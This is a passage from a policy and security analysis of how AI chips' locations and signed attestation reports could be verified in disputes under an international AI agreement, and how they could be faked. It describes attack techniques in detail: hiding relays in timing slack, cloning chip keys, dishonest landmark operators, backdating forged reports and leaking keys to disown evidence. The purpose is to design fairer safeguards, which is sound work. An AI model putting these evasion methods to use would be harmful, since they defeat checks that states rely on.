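Some systems estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. Typical delays are longer because traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a party with a private fibre line can beat them and make a chip look nearer than it is. IAPS puts the rent for such a line at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which a government could easily afford. Selectively adding delays can also shift these estimates. IAPS cites experiments that moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping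 detection. A "most likely location" is therefore much weaker evidence than an upper limit on distance, even if it looks more precise on a map.

Pass-or-fail checks hide the same problem. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, simulated a system in which a chip answers through a nearby mobile-phone base station and passes if it beats a time threshold. The threshold *T* has to accommodate slow but honest answers, which leaves a gap above the fastest honest answer, *T*ₘᵢₙ. Someone could hide a relay in that gap, up to a distance of roughly

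*d*(hidden) = *v*(*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ)/2

Each millisecond of slack allows a chip to be about 100 km farther away. In the simulations, ordinary 5G service left 39.28 ms of slack, enough in principle for about 3,900 km, while a low-latency service left 2.60 ms, or 260 km. If an inspector using ordinary 5G recorded only "pass", the chip might have been in another country.

Honest chips also fail such checks occasionally. Rajaraman and colleagues set the threshold so that about one honest answer in 1,000 arrives too late. An accuser who challenged an honest chip 100,000 times would collect about 100 late answers and could show the council only those. The proposed system flags a chip only after nine late answers in its last 1,000, which should happen to an honest chip in about one in a million runs of 1,000 answers, if late answers are independent. This rule protects the accused only if the council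 sees every measurement.

### A copied key near the landmark

The distance limit applies to whatever device signed the answer, which is certain to be the chip only if the key exists nowhere else. An accuser with a cloned key could place an ordinary server near a landmark and have it answer in 1 ms. This would appear to prove that the accused's chip was within 100 km, while the real chip was running 3,000 km away. The attack would work even if the landmark's operator was honest and its clock was perfect.

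Advocates of timing-based location checks, including IAPS, know that the method depends on the chip's key staying secret. The usual worry is that an owner will copy its own chip's key to hide where the chip has gone. But an accuser with a copy of the key could also make the chip appear to be anywhere the accuser can rent a server.

An accuser that hasn't cloned a key could take its own chip into the accused state's territory, perhaps by renting space in a commercial data centre. Every measurement, including the location, would then be true, and only the claim about who controlled the chip would be false. This is another case of relabelling, and timing can't detect it.

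### When the accuser runs the landmark

An accuser that runs a landmark can make a chip seem closer than it is without having the chip's key. The chip signs the nonce, but the landmark records how long the answer took. The accuser can challenge the accused's real chip, receive the answer after 40 ms and record 4 ms. This cuts the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark from 4,000 km to 400 km, and the chip's signature remains valid.

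*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for proving the location of internet servers. A dishonest server can only lengthen the delay that an honest measurer records, but a dishonest measurer can report any delay, including one shorter than the true one. Both sides sign each exchange. The signatures prove that the exchange took place, but the measurer still supplies the figure for how long it took.

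A landmark's operator can also lie about where the landmark is. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, one of three measuring servers claims a false position, and the ordinary calculation then places a machine in Mexico instead of the United States. Rajaraman and colleagues consider an outside attacker who impersonates a landmark by setting up a base station that imitates an approved one. They propose checking the chip's report against the phone company's connection records, but have not yet simulated this check. In a framing, the check would depend on trusting the phone company.

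Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark network for AI chips, at a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that someone has already built a rudimentary prototype with H100s, and NVIDIA is developing a system that estimates location from communication delays with its own servers. Scher and Thiergart rated such tracking as feasible within two to four years, at relatively low precision. Having chipmakers run the landmarks is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but if the United States used the results against a rival, an American company would have made every measurement and the rival would have no way to check them.

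The accused would depend less on the landmark if its chips also measured the delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant devices that enforce rules on AI chips, suggests that such a device could contact the landmark and measure the delay itself. If the landmark recorded 4 ms, the accused could then produce a signed record of 40 ms from the chip. The accuser would probably reply that the accused had slowed the connection or tampered with the chip, so the conflicting records would not settle the dispute.

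### What independent landmarks repair

Using several landmarks under separate control largely prevents a single dishonest landmark from faking a chip's location. The chip has to be inside every honest landmark's circle, so one false circle around the accused state's mountains would conflict with the others unless those were very wide. In each direction, Sheng and colleagues discard as many of the tightest limits as there might be dishonest servers, so a few servers that report impossibly short delays can't determine the result.

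Using many measuring stations also makes ordinary errors easier to spot. When Alpay and Alpay located a rented B200 GPU with 169 public stations, one distant station reported a reply time that would have required a signal faster than light, probably because its operator had registered the wrong location. The calculation discarded that reading, and the other 168 stations placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. An accuser who relied on that one station alone would have had a result that looked signed and precise but was completely wrong.

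This protection makes location estimates less precise. With 450 measuring servers, Sheng and colleagues could confirm that about 45% of honest machines were within 100 km of their claimed positions, and about 95% within 1,000 km. That would often be enough to show which continent a chip was on, but not which side of a border it was on.

It also fails if too many servers are dishonest. In simulations by Kohls and Diaz, false locations were accepted only when dishonest servers made up more than 30% of the network, but results for honest servers began to suffer above 20%. If an accuser and its allies ran five of an agreement's 20 landmarks, they would control 25%, which might be enough to make an honest chip's true location look doubtful.

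The number of independent operators matters more than the number of servers, because servers are cheap. IAPS very tentatively estimates that a landmark server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, an accuser could add 100 landmarks for at most $300,000 up front and $650,000 a year. An agreement should therefore limit each state's share of landmarks, counting those run by its companies and close allies. Kohls and Diaz assign measurements by public lottery and publish the results in a log that nobody can alter, so that an attacker can't choose friendly servers for a particular target or quietly drop inconvenient readings.

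Adding more honest landmarks does not protect against a cloned key. Landmarks observe only messages and times, so an accuser with copies of the key on servers near several of them could produce consistent measurements for a place where there is no chip. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) describes a 2009 proof that no non-quantum protocol can securely verify a position against several cooperating attackers, even if some computations are too hard for them. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* explains that the usual workaround is to ensure the verifier can distinguish the real device from its accomplices. This works only while the accomplices don't have the device's secret keys.

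A council that received matching results from 20 independent landmarks could be fairly sure that nobody had falsified the timings. It would still need to know whether the real chip could answer from somewhere else at the same moment, and it could not learn that from the results if the landmarks had not challenged the accused's own site.

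## How fast does revocation expose a stolen key?

A copied key can answer fresh nonces and satisfy honest landmarks until the manufacturer revokes the chip's certificate and verifiers stop accepting it. In the best-documented case, Intel revoked a stolen key twelve days after researchers announced that they could steal such keys. But somebody has to discover a theft and convince the manufacturer of it before the manufacturer will revoke the certificate, and a forger who uses a key quietly, perhaps only once, leaves little evidence.

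### How verifiers learn that a certificate is bad

A US military security requirement, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The network device must be configured to implement certificate revocation checking* (2025), names two sources for a certificate's status, certificate revocation lists and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A revocation list is a file of revoked serial numbers that the issuer signs and periodically replaces. Verifiers download it and check certificates against their own copy. With OCSP, a verifier asks the issuer's server about a single certificate and gets a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown.

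A revocation list is only as recent as the last download, and a status answer may be a stored copy, so either can be out of date. A 2007 standard for busy status servers made answers smaller and allowed others to cache them, according to Unmitigated Risk, the website of one of the standard's co-authors. A nonce would prove that an answer is fresh, but it is optional in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, and the sample request there leaves it out.

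Some verifiers work offline for good reasons. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a software vendor's manual, has customers load AMD's revocation list in advance. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises verifier that stores NVIDIA's status responses, for isolated networks or organisations that must keep data under local control. A treaty inspector might well want such a verifier, but it would miss any revocations since its last refresh, and the inspector would still depend on NVIDIA for the data. Intel notes that its own optional local verifier for GPUs has the same dependence.

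### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can revoke

Each manufacturer controls the status data for its own chips. An owner who suspects a theft can only ask the manufacturer to act, and what the manufacturer can do depends on how it issues certificates.

| Manufacturer | One chip | A whole product line | A firmware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes, by listing the machine's certificate | Yes, through reference data for that processor type | Yes, through new reference data |
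| AMD | Apparently not, with an ordinary list | Yes, through the product family's certificate | In effect, if verifiers demand a newer version |
| NVIDIA | Yes, through the device identity certificate | Probably, through the model certificate | Yes, through the certificate behind the reference files |

AMD is in the weakest position to revoke a single stolen key. The IETF describes a certificate chain from the chip to its product family to AMD's root. A library documented on pkg.go.dev fetches revocation lists by product line, with a separate address for the keys that AMD supplies to cloud companies. An ordinary revocation list identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for one stolen key would match every chip in the family. AMD could stop issuing certificates for that chip, but this would not affect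 copies that people already have. Verifiers can keep their own lists of banned chip identifiers, but they need to be told which chips to ban.

AMD relies on version numbers instead. Its older processors signed with one fixed key, so a thief who took the key through outdated firmware could sign reports claiming any firmware version. AMD introduced versioned keys to prevent this. But anyone with the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted can derive the keys for every version and again sign for any of them.

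NVIDIA can revoke a single chip's certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, its status service has covered H100 certificates since July 2023, along with the certificates behind the reference files for drivers and firmware. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a GPU whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement. The chip cannot generate a new identity key, and replacing 5,000 H100s would cost the victim about $150 million, so the victim has a strong reason not to report a mere suspicion. A certificate hold is a milder status, and NVIDIA provides a warning for it in its attestation results. Under the general standard for revocation lists, an issuer can lift a hold after an investigation.

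Intel's server processors can recover more easily. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates any ownership statement the operator signed for the old one. A report forged with the old key then fails if the verifier also requires a current ownership statement. Otherwise, the verifier would still accept the report until Intel revoked the old certificate.

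The procedure for a suspected theft is less clear. In a post on Intel's forum titled *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a user named Elod asked how a machine recovers after its key leaks, how long this takes and when verifiers start rejecting the old key. Elod pointed out that a thief could take the key from a processor months or years before a second-hand buyer installs it. The post still had no public reply in November 2025.

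### Twelve days in 2025

The TEE.fail researchers gave Intel unusually clear grounds for revoking a key. They told Intel about their attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, and published on 28 October. They also ran a bot that produced false attestation reports signed with a genuine Intel key, and supplied a small program for checking them.

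Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. It told everyone who verifies SGX or TDX reports to use copies dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. With the new list, a verifier should reject the bot's reports. The researchers' checking program came with a stored copy of the old list, and Intel warned that it would still accept those reports.

Intel's notice doesn't give the bot's start date. The researchers probably launched it with the paper, in which case the key was publicly usable for twelve days before Intel revoked it, or for less time if they launched it later. Intel revoked the key more than six months after learning, in April, that such keys could be stolen, though it may not have known then which key to revoke.

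Twelve days is respectably fast. Intel revoked the key even though it regards physical attacks as out of scope, so an owner whose key was stolen that way can hope Intel will revoke it too. But anyone with the equipment can extract another key, and *TEE Anchor* states that, as of 2026, waiting for hardware that resists the attack is unrealistic. Some services now accept only processors they already know. The TEE.fail researchers report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre.

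In a dispute, the most important point is that the same false report can pass or fail depending on which revocation list the check uses. An accuser could bring a laptop to the council, run an official-looking check offline, and get a pass weeks after the revocation. The council should ask which list the laptop used and when it was dated, then repeat the check with a current list.

### Why a framer's key would last longer

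The time between a theft and the last verifier's rejection of the key has three parts:

*time exposed* = *time to notice* + *time to decide* + *time to refresh*

The bot reduced the first two to almost nothing because its operators had announced the theft, anyone could request a specimen, and each specimen identified the certificate Intel had to revoke. Intel also did not have to decide who was lying.

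A framer would keep the theft secret. If it stole the key from a shipment, the accused might never notice, and the manufacturer would see no unusual traffic, because someone who holds a key can sign without contacting anyone. The accused would probably learn which key was involved when the accuser presented the report, but not if the accuser showed only a summary to protect an informer. An agreement should therefore require an accuser to hand over the full report and its certificates.

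Deciding whether to revoke the key would also be harder. Intel invites anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to contact its security team. But an accused state would be asking the company to revoke the key behind the evidence against it, and a guilty state would make the same request as an innocent one. The manufacturer might reasonably wait for proof, and the council might take the unrevoked certificate as a sign that the report was sound. A status of "good" means only that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate, so it should not count as evidence about whether somebody has secretly copied the key.

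### Slow recovery, then and now

Verifiers can be slow to act on a flaw even after it becomes public. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, documented this in Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX to hide its users' transactions. A flaw in Intel processors was disclosed that August, but Secret Network still admitted vulnerable machines. The researchers used one to extract the network's master key, which could decrypt private transactions going back to the first.

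The survey attributed such failures to SGX's slow updates and the manual work they required. Owners had to wait for their computer's maker to release an update, then install it themselves. A company could either reject every outdated machine and shut out paying customers, or accept them and trust machines it knew to be vulnerable.

Intel has since made fast action possible. When it fixes a firmware flaw, it issues new reference data that verifiers can use to recognise machines without the fix. Since 2023, verifiers have been able to get this data on the day of disclosure by asking for the "early" version, but those that don't ask now wait a year. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists 10 February 2026 as the early date for one set of TDX fixes and 10 February 2027 as the standard date.

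In December 2026, two honest verifiers can therefore disagree about the same TDX report, even though both use data that Intel has signed. A verifier using the early data marks a machine without February's fixes as out of date, while one using the standard data passes it. An accuser with a key stolen from outdated firmware would prefer the standard data, and one who wanted an honest state's machines to look neglected would use the early data. An agreement should specify one setting for everyone, preferably the early one, with a grace period for owners to install updates.

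The data can also be wrong. In August 2025 Intel planned a correction for three processor families because its early data had listed a larger update than the flaw required. Until the correction, an owner who had done everything needed to fix the flaw could still get less than the best attestation result.

### A report dated before the theft

Suppose a thief copies a chip's key on 1 March. In April the accuser uses the copy to sign a report backdated to 10 January, and on 1 June the manufacturer revokes the certificate. For the 92 days between theft and revocation, every status check returns "good", so a council that ruled in May would have had no technical reason to doubt the report. It should be able to reopen the case in June.

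A certificate status response saved in January would show that the certificate was valid then, but not that the report already existed.

Criminals have already backdated software signed with stolen keys. Hackers who broke into NVIDIA in early 2022 took two certificates that the company used to sign its programs, and malware signed with them soon appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. The certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded some drivers signed with expired certificates so that old hardware would keep working. In July 2023 the security company Cisco Talos described attackers who falsely dated new malicious drivers to before 29 July 2015, because Windows applied looser rules to drivers signed before that day.

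A trusted timestamp prevents this, in the same way as depositing a report's hash with an independent party. A time-stamping service adds the current time *t* to the hash and signs both with its own key, *k*ₜ:

*s* = Sign(*k*ₜ, *H*(report) and *t*)

A dishonest timestamping service could still lie about the time, so it is safer to use two or three in different countries. To make even its own records hard to falsify, the company Surety began in 1995 to print a hash summarising its customers' documents in the *New York Times* every week. Anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have had to change the newspapers in every library.

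After the revocation on 1 June, the council has to decide which of the key's reports still count. It could adopt one of three rules:

- The date rule rejects reports dated on or after 1 March.
- The timestamp rule rejects reports without an outside timestamp from before 1 March.
- The blanket rule rejects everything the key ever signed.

| Report | Date rule | Timestamp rule | Blanket rule |
|---|---|---|---|
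| Forged in April, dated 10 January, no timestamp | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Forged and timestamped on 15 April | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| True, signed and timestamped on 10 January | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects (wrong) |
| True, signed on 10 January, no timestamp | Accepts | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) |
| True, signed and timestamped on 15 April | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) |

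The date rule is useless against a framer, who can write any date on the file. The timestamp rule accepts neither forgery. It rejects two true reports, but the council cannot distinguish either one from a forgery using the signatures and dates alone. An untimestamped report dated 10 January looks the same whether the chip signed it that day or a thief signed it in April, so any rule that accepted the true one would accept the forged one too. The blanket rule stops no additional forgeries, and it rejects the January report whose timestamp proves that it predates the theft.

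So the timestamp rule is the best of the three, provided the council knows when the theft happened. If it wrongly believes the theft happened on 1 May, it will accept the forgery timestamped 15 April. The safe course is to use the earliest possible date of the theft. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for this, the invalidity date. It can be earlier than the revocation date, and whoever sets it decides which old reports the council still accepts.

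If somebody could have copied the key while the chip was in transit, the possible theft predates every timestamp from the accused's period of ownership. The timestamp rule then gives the same result as the blanket rule, and the accuser loses any true reports from that chip. That loss is acceptable when there is good evidence that a copy exists, but the mere possibility of copying should not be enough to reject the reports, since every chip has been in transit at some point.

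### When a state leaks its own key

A guilty state could exploit revocation. After inspectors collected true reports from one of its chips, the state could extract the chip's key, leak it on a hackers' forum, and claim that anyone might have signed the reports.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed an open and well-meant version of this in 2020. Mail providers such as Google sign outgoing messages, so a thief who publishes stolen email can prove that it is genuine. To protect users' privacy, Green asked Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old ones, so that anyone could forge an old message and the signatures would no longer prove anything. Publishing attestation keys in the same way would destroy the evidence against a state that had cheated.

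Under the blanket rule, the leak would work perfectly. The timestamp rule limits the damage because reports that inspectors timestamped before the leak remain valid. The date rule would also preserve the old reports, but it would allow backdated forgeries. Inspectors should therefore timestamp each report on the day they receive it, before the state has a reason to leak keys.

The state would then have to claim that the theft happened before the inspectors' first timestamp. An agreement could count a theft from the day the owner reports it, unless outside evidence such as a carrier's records points to an earlier date. This would be hard on an innocent state whose chip was intercepted, because it would learn of the copied key only from the accusation. No date rule is fair to both sides, so the council would have to look at evidence other than the signature.

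Each GPU has its own key, so a state that wanted to disown reports from 5,000 chips would have to leak 5,000 keys, which would be hard to explain as an accident. It would be easier to leak one key and argue that every GPU of that model is unsafe. The council could respond by requiring timestamps on every report from that model, and still accept the timestamped reports it already has.

An agreement could also treat a chip with a revoked certificate as unmonitored, and require the owner to switch it off until it gets a new identity or is replaced. A state that leaked its own GPU keys would then lose the use of those GPUs. But an accuser could steal a rival's keys and publish them to force the rival to shut down its chips, without having to fake a violation. The owner should be allowed to keep such chips running under human inspection until replacements arrive.

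### Who should control revocation?

If the United States accused a rival based on a forged report, the company that could revoke the key would be under US jurisdiction, and a secret order might forbid it from doing so.

A manufacturer could also abuse its power to revoke. Under pressure, it could revoke an honest state's certificates just before an inspection, so that the state's chips failed attestation. NVIDIA would advise buying replacements, but export controls might prevent that. The manufacturer could also help the accuser's side by revoking a key that had signed true but embarrassing reports. If states check certificate status online, the manufacturer could give them different answers. A public list reduces this risk because every state can keep a copy and compare it with the others' copies.

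Russia has already faced this dependence with website certificates. In March 2022, after Western sanctions left Russian websites unable to renew their certificates with foreign companies, Russia set up its own issuer, but the major foreign browsers did not trust it. If a state set up its own issuer for AI chips, its accusers would likewise not trust that issuer.

Manufacturers are the first to hear about most flaws, so they should keep the power to revoke certificates for their ordinary customers. But revocation doesn't have to determine what counts as evidence under an agreement. The agreement's members could keep a separate list of disputed keys, open to all of them, with the suspected date of each theft and the reasons for the entry. Any member, including the accused, could have a key put on hold at once. During the hold, the council could not rule against anyone based on that key's signature.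 A panel that excluded both the accuser and the accused would then set the theft date and apply the timestamp rule.

If a hold is easy to get, a guilty state would request one every time to cause delay. The agreement should limit holds to perhaps 60 days and let inspections and the examination of other evidence continue in the meantime. If somebody used the key to sign a message chosen by the inspectors while the inspectors held the real chip sealed and switched off, the panel would need no discretion. The key should go on the revocation list that day, even if the manufacturer or its government objected.

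## What evidence can show that a signed report is false?

While a disputed key is on hold, the accused has to find evidence that the report is false. The signature is unlikely to provide any, because a thief with the true signing key does the same calculation as the chip. In a deterministic scheme, one key and one message always give the same signature, so the forged signature is identical to the one the chip would produce. Kiktenko, Kudinov and colleagues (2019), in *Proof-of-forgery for hash-based signatures*, conclude that once a forger has the true key, the signer cannot convince anyone that the message came from somebody else.

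The accused therefore needs evidence other than the signature: records of what the chip signed, the chip itself, or measurements of its hardware and location. Most of this evidence is useful only if somebody collected it before the accusation.

### Two reports with the same number

A chip could number its reports by adding one to a counter in protected memory each time it signs a report and including the new number in the signed text. A thief with a cloned key can sign any number, but the real chip keeps counting, so two different reports may have the same number.

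W3C's *Web Authentication*, a standard for logging in to websites with a security key (a small device that signs login requests), recommends a signature counter to help detect cloned keys. The website stores the last number it received from the key. If the next one isn't higher, somebody may have copied the key.

Suppose a chip in the accused state signs report number 41,207 on 14 March, listing ordinary firmware. In June the accuser presents a different report with the same number, signed with the same key, that lists forbidden firmware. Both signatures are valid. A working chip uses each number only once, so the council knows something went wrong, but there are several possible causes. Somebody may have cloned the key, the chip may have lost its count in a power failure and resumed from an older value, or the accused may have extracted its own chip's key and signed the harmless report to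 discredit a true one.

The council can't tell from the numbers which report is genuine. W3C warns that a mismatch can come from a clone, a malfunction or messages processed out of order, and that it doesn't show which device is the original. *Cryptographic tamper evidence* (2003) proposes signatures that can expose tampering even after a thief has learned every secret in the system, but it may still be impossible to tell which signature is the forger's.

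An earlier copy of the report would help. If the accused sent a hash of its report to three independent parties on 14 March, and the accuser can't show that its own version existed before June, the accused's version is much more credible. If neither side deposited anything, the council can't tell which version is genuine. Even an early deposit is not conclusive, because a state that planned to cheat could extract its chip's key, deposit a harmless report numbered 41,207, and then let the chip sign an incriminating report with the same number.

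A careful forger would look for an unused counter number. Suppose the deposits include number 41,190 on 10 March and number 41,260 on 20 March. A forged report dated 15 March needs one of the 69 numbers in between. If the counter rises by one with each report and the accused deposits every report, genuine reports will have used all 69. W3C's standard lets the counter rise by any positive amount, which would leave gaps for a forger, so a counter meant for evidence should rise by exactly one.

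ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) reports that the vast majority of security keys have a counter, but that websites that check it treat a mismatch as a passing glitch. Its writer had never heard of a counter catching an attack. If a site only rejects the login, the attacker can raise the number and try again. An agreement would have to require more after the first duplicate, such as suspending the key and examining the chip.

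GPUs would probably need new firmware to put such a counter in their attestation reports. Baker and colleagues propose something close to this, a count of the workload certificates a chip has issued. An innocent owner could use that count to show that its chip had issued fewer certificates than the accuser presented.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash-linked log ties each report to all the earlier ones:

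*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th report, and *h*ᵢ is a hash that depends on every report so far. Changing an old report changes every later hash, so anyone with a copy of the latest hash will notice. DSHR's Blog (2011) recommends linked hashes for long-term records because they don't rely on a secret, remarking that "secrets don't ring a bell when they leak". The method can detect tampering but can't restore deleted reports, so the accused also needs copies of them.

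A thief with the signing key can still fork the log by signing a different entry 41,207 after the true entry 41,206 and continuing from there. Each branch is internally consistent. The council can see that there are two, but it can't tell which existed first unless someone outside the dispute received a hash from one of them at the time and kept a copy. Sending the latest hash to outsiders every day would provide this evidence, and each hash is only 32 bytes long if the log uses SHA-256, a common hash function.

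Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, built a linked record of 240 hardware measurements. If anyone changes a single byte, the check fails, unless that person can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. But an unaltered record can still have been false from the start. In the same study, an adversary who knew in advance which random test the verifier would use could get a half-wrong calculation past it, and a coordinated version of the attack fooled four witnesses at once. Alpay and Başaran fixed this by deriving the test from the claimed result. No such test exists for a temperature or an IP address, so a linked log of telemetry can expose later edits but not readings the operator invented.

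The best working model for a public log is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar break-in. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the newer of its two versions. Public logs record the certificates that issuers create for websites. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate within a set time. Browsers can reject certificates that lack this timestamp, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

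The logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). Anyone with the entry can compute *c*, combine it with those two values and compare the result with the published root. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log, and for 41,207 reports it needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. A similar proof of at most 17 hashes shows that today's log still contains every entry from an earlier version, in the same order.

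The operator signs each root, so if it removes an entry, anyone who compares the old and new roots can obtain signed proof of its misconduct. A dishonest operator could instead show different logs to different people, a problem Laurie and colleagues leave to future work. The few dozen members of an AI agreement could handle it more easily than billions of browsers can, by exchanging the roots they receive every week.

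Somebody also has to check the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer called Fina created twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the American company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone can search the logs, but Cloudflare learned of the certificates from outsiders, according to its report *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) had described them publicly on 3 September, when three were still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. A state that doesn't monitor the log could miss a forged chip certificate for as long as Cloudflare missed these.

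A manufacturer of AI chips could publicly log every certificate it issued, so a certificate for an invented chip would have to appear in the log. The agreement's members could keep another log for hashes of attestation reports. If the council accepted only logged reports, an accuser with a cloned key would have to log its forgery on the day it claimed to have received it, and the accused could ask for an inspection while the evidence was fresh. But a state with a hidden data centre would never log its chips' reports, so the rule would also exclude genuine reports from an informer. It would be better to accept unlogged reports and give them less weight.

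### Proof that somebody broke the mathematics

A forger who computes a key from public information, instead of stealing it, may leave evidence in the signature. Fail-stop signatures are designed to let the signer prove this kind of forgery. In *That's not my signature!*, Boschini, Dahari and colleagues illustrate this with a scheme for signing a single bit. The signer chooses two secret numbers, *r*₀ and *r*₁, and publishes their hashes, then signs a 0 by revealing *r*₀ or a 1 by revealing *r*₁.

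In the fail-stop version, the secret numbers are longer than the hashes, so many numbers share each hash. If they are 10 bits longer, about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, different numbers have the same hash as *r*₁. A forger who has broken the hash function can find one of them, *r*′, but can't tell which one the signer chose. The chance that *r*′ happens to equal *r*₁ is only about one in 1,000. Otherwise the signer can publish both numbers, which satisfy

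*H*(*r*₁) = *H*(*r*′), with *r*₁ ≠ *r*′

Nobody should be able to find such a pair while the hash function is secure, so the pair proves that somebody has broken it. Ordinary ECDSA doesn't allow this kind of proof, because each public key *K* has exactly one signing key *k*. A forger who computes *k* has the chip's own key, so the forged signatures can't be distinguished from the chip's. *Extremely Simple (Almost) Fail-Stop ECDSA Signatures* (Yaksetig, 2024) proposes an addition to ECDSA that relies on a hash function remaining secure. This addition would matter a good deal if the weaknesses announced in December 2026 turn out to affect ECDSA.

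Pfitzmann, an early researcher on these schemes, argues that they spare courts from deciding "blindly" whether somebody has broken the mathematics. When Boschini and colleagues adapted SPHINCS+, a post-quantum scheme that the United States has standardised, to this kind of scheme, its signatures grew from 7,856 bytes to 11,790 or 23,580, depending on the method, which is still small enough for an attestation report. A chip would also need a built-in way to produce the proof, because only the chip has the secret.

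The main limitation for an accused state is that fail-stop signatures can't expose a forgery made with stolen secrets, because a thief who has copied *r*₁ will reveal the same *r*₁ as the chip would. A proof of forgery also doesn't identify the forger. Kiktenko and colleagues point out that a signer who had secretly broken the scheme could forge its own signature and claim to be the victim. A council should consider this possibility if the accused has some of the world's best cryptographers.

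### Handing over the chip

If the accused state admits that it owns the chip, it can hand the chip to inspectors, who send it a fresh nonce to sign. A valid signature shows that the state has the chip, or at least a device with its key. It doesn't show that the disputed report is false, because a thief may also have the key.

If the disputed report is number 52,000 and the chip's counter has only reached 44,100, the chip didn't sign that report, unless somebody turned the counter back. Inspectors can also compare the firmware listed in the report with the accused's maintenance records and look for signs that someone has opened the chip's package. An intact package doesn't rule out theft of the signing key, since a thief could have extracted it with software or copied it at the factory.

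An alibi for the chip would be stronger evidence. If the disputed report contains a public random value from 3 May, and the chip spent that whole week switched off in the inspectors' sealed store, then someone signed the report without the chip. Inspectors could create such alibis by taking a few randomly chosen chips into storage each week and keeping the list secret. If they held 50 of a state's 5,000 chips, and an accuser forged reports from 100 chips for that week, the chance that at least one of those chips was in storage would be about 64%. The state would lose the use of only 1% of its chips.

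A state that says it never owned the chip can't use any of this evidence. A state hiding the chip would say the same thing, so failing to produce it is not evidence of guilt. The accuser should have to show that the chip belonged to the state.

If the accuser claims to have an informer at a hidden site, the council could ask the accuser to send the informer a fresh nonce for the chip to sign. A valid signature would show that the accuser's side can still reach the chip or a copy of its key. If the signature came while inspectors were at the site with the power off, it must have been made somewhere else. An honest accuser might refuse the request, because contacting the informer could get them caught.

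### Recognising a chip by its hardware

An attacker who copies a GPU's key can't copy the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these differences, rather than a key, to identify a chip. In the test, the GPU's many processing units race to read and increase a shared number, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier chooses a seed, a number that determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an attacker can't reuse the answer to one seed for another.

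Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the test ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds. This made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the register and two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU in 98.8% of cases. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. At the lower end of that interval, the test would still misidentify 75 of 5,000 chips.

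A real dispute would be harder than this test, in which the software looked for the closest match among 24 registered GPUs and the right one was always among them. To show that a chip is not on any register, inspectors would need a test that can also report no match. Tee and Happel also say they have not yet established whether fingerprints survive years of use, transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an adversary could simulate a chip quickly enough to fake its answer.

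Somebody has to record the fingerprints before the chip is sold. Using a new seed each week for five years would require 260 seeds, and running each one eight times would take about 100 minutes per chip. The register of these fingerprints would contain the expected result of every future test, so an accuser who copied it could present a matching fingerprint for a chip it had never touched. An agreement that adopted fingerprints would have to guard the register as carefully as a database of signing keys.

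Fingerprints would help most when the accused produces a chip and the accuser calls it a decoy loaded with a copied key. A match with the factory's register would be good evidence that the chip is not a decoy, provided the accused had no access to the register. The fingerprint test is weaker as a location check because it takes so long. Someone who could run it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance.

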